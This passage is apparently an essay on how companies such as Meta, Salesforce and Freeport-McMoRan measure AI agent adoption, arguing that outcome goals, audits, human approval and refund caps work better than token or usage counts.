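In September 2026 Meta told its engineers that it would not judge their impact by token counts or AI adoption dashboards. Managers are instead to look at the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* (龙) reports that token use had been one of hundreds of measures in the company's performance system. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Meta calls the change a clarification and says it has always judged people by their contributions, though some employees disagree.

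According to the same memo, agents already assist with 93% of Meta's code changes. Meta dropped the usage measure when usage had little room left to grow, so its experience can't show whether outcome goals alone would have got people to start using agents. Its experience does fit the argument that a push for adoption is most useful early on and should then end.

Other companies describe a similar change in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026). Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology company Kyndryl, says the company spent its first year counting agents, which "wasn't telling me the true story". Salesforce went from hundreds of internal agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan sets separate measures for each process it gives to agents. Its agents processed about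 $500 million of invoices for one product line in six months, and the company reports significant savings.

Salesforce made its change to address a lack of focus, but the change may have helped safety most. A team with ten weeks for testing can check three agents much more thoroughly than 300.

Companies still set usage goals, even some that criticise them. Charter, a publication about work, quotes Zapier's head of personnel as saying that "97% adoption rates mean almost nothing". But it also reports that Upwork required every employee to have an AI-focused goal in the first half of 2026 and has added AI expectations to its promotion criteria.

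An outcome goal removes the reward for filler, but it can put as much pressure on testing as an adoption target does. In its memo, Meta asks for faster iteration as well as higher quality, and speed is much easier to measure. Savings can also look good for months before an auditor finds invoices an agent paid twice. For a refund agent, a safer outcome goal would be the number of refunds a later audit finds correct, minus a heavy penalty for each wrong one. The companies' accounts suggest that managers find outcome goals more useful, but they don't show that the agents fail less often.

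### When there is too little data

Most of these designs suit large companies best. Google can run controlled comparisons because it has thousands of incidents to learn from. A small firm whose agent issues five refunds a week would need 60 weeks to collect 299 clean runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that a deployment may never gather enough observations of rare actions with serious consequences. In that case, even a spotless record can't earn the agent wider authority.

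The firm could use the vendor's records from other customers, but the vendor wants to sell the agent, and those customers' refunds may be simpler than the firm's. The firm could also keep having a person approve every refund, which takes little work at five a week.

A cap on the size of each refund is often the better choice. If the cap cuts the loss per failure from 99 to 9, the firm needs only 29 clean runs, which takes about six weeks. A person handles larger refunds, and the firm can still count those customers towards its usage figure because the agent handled the request until the handoff.
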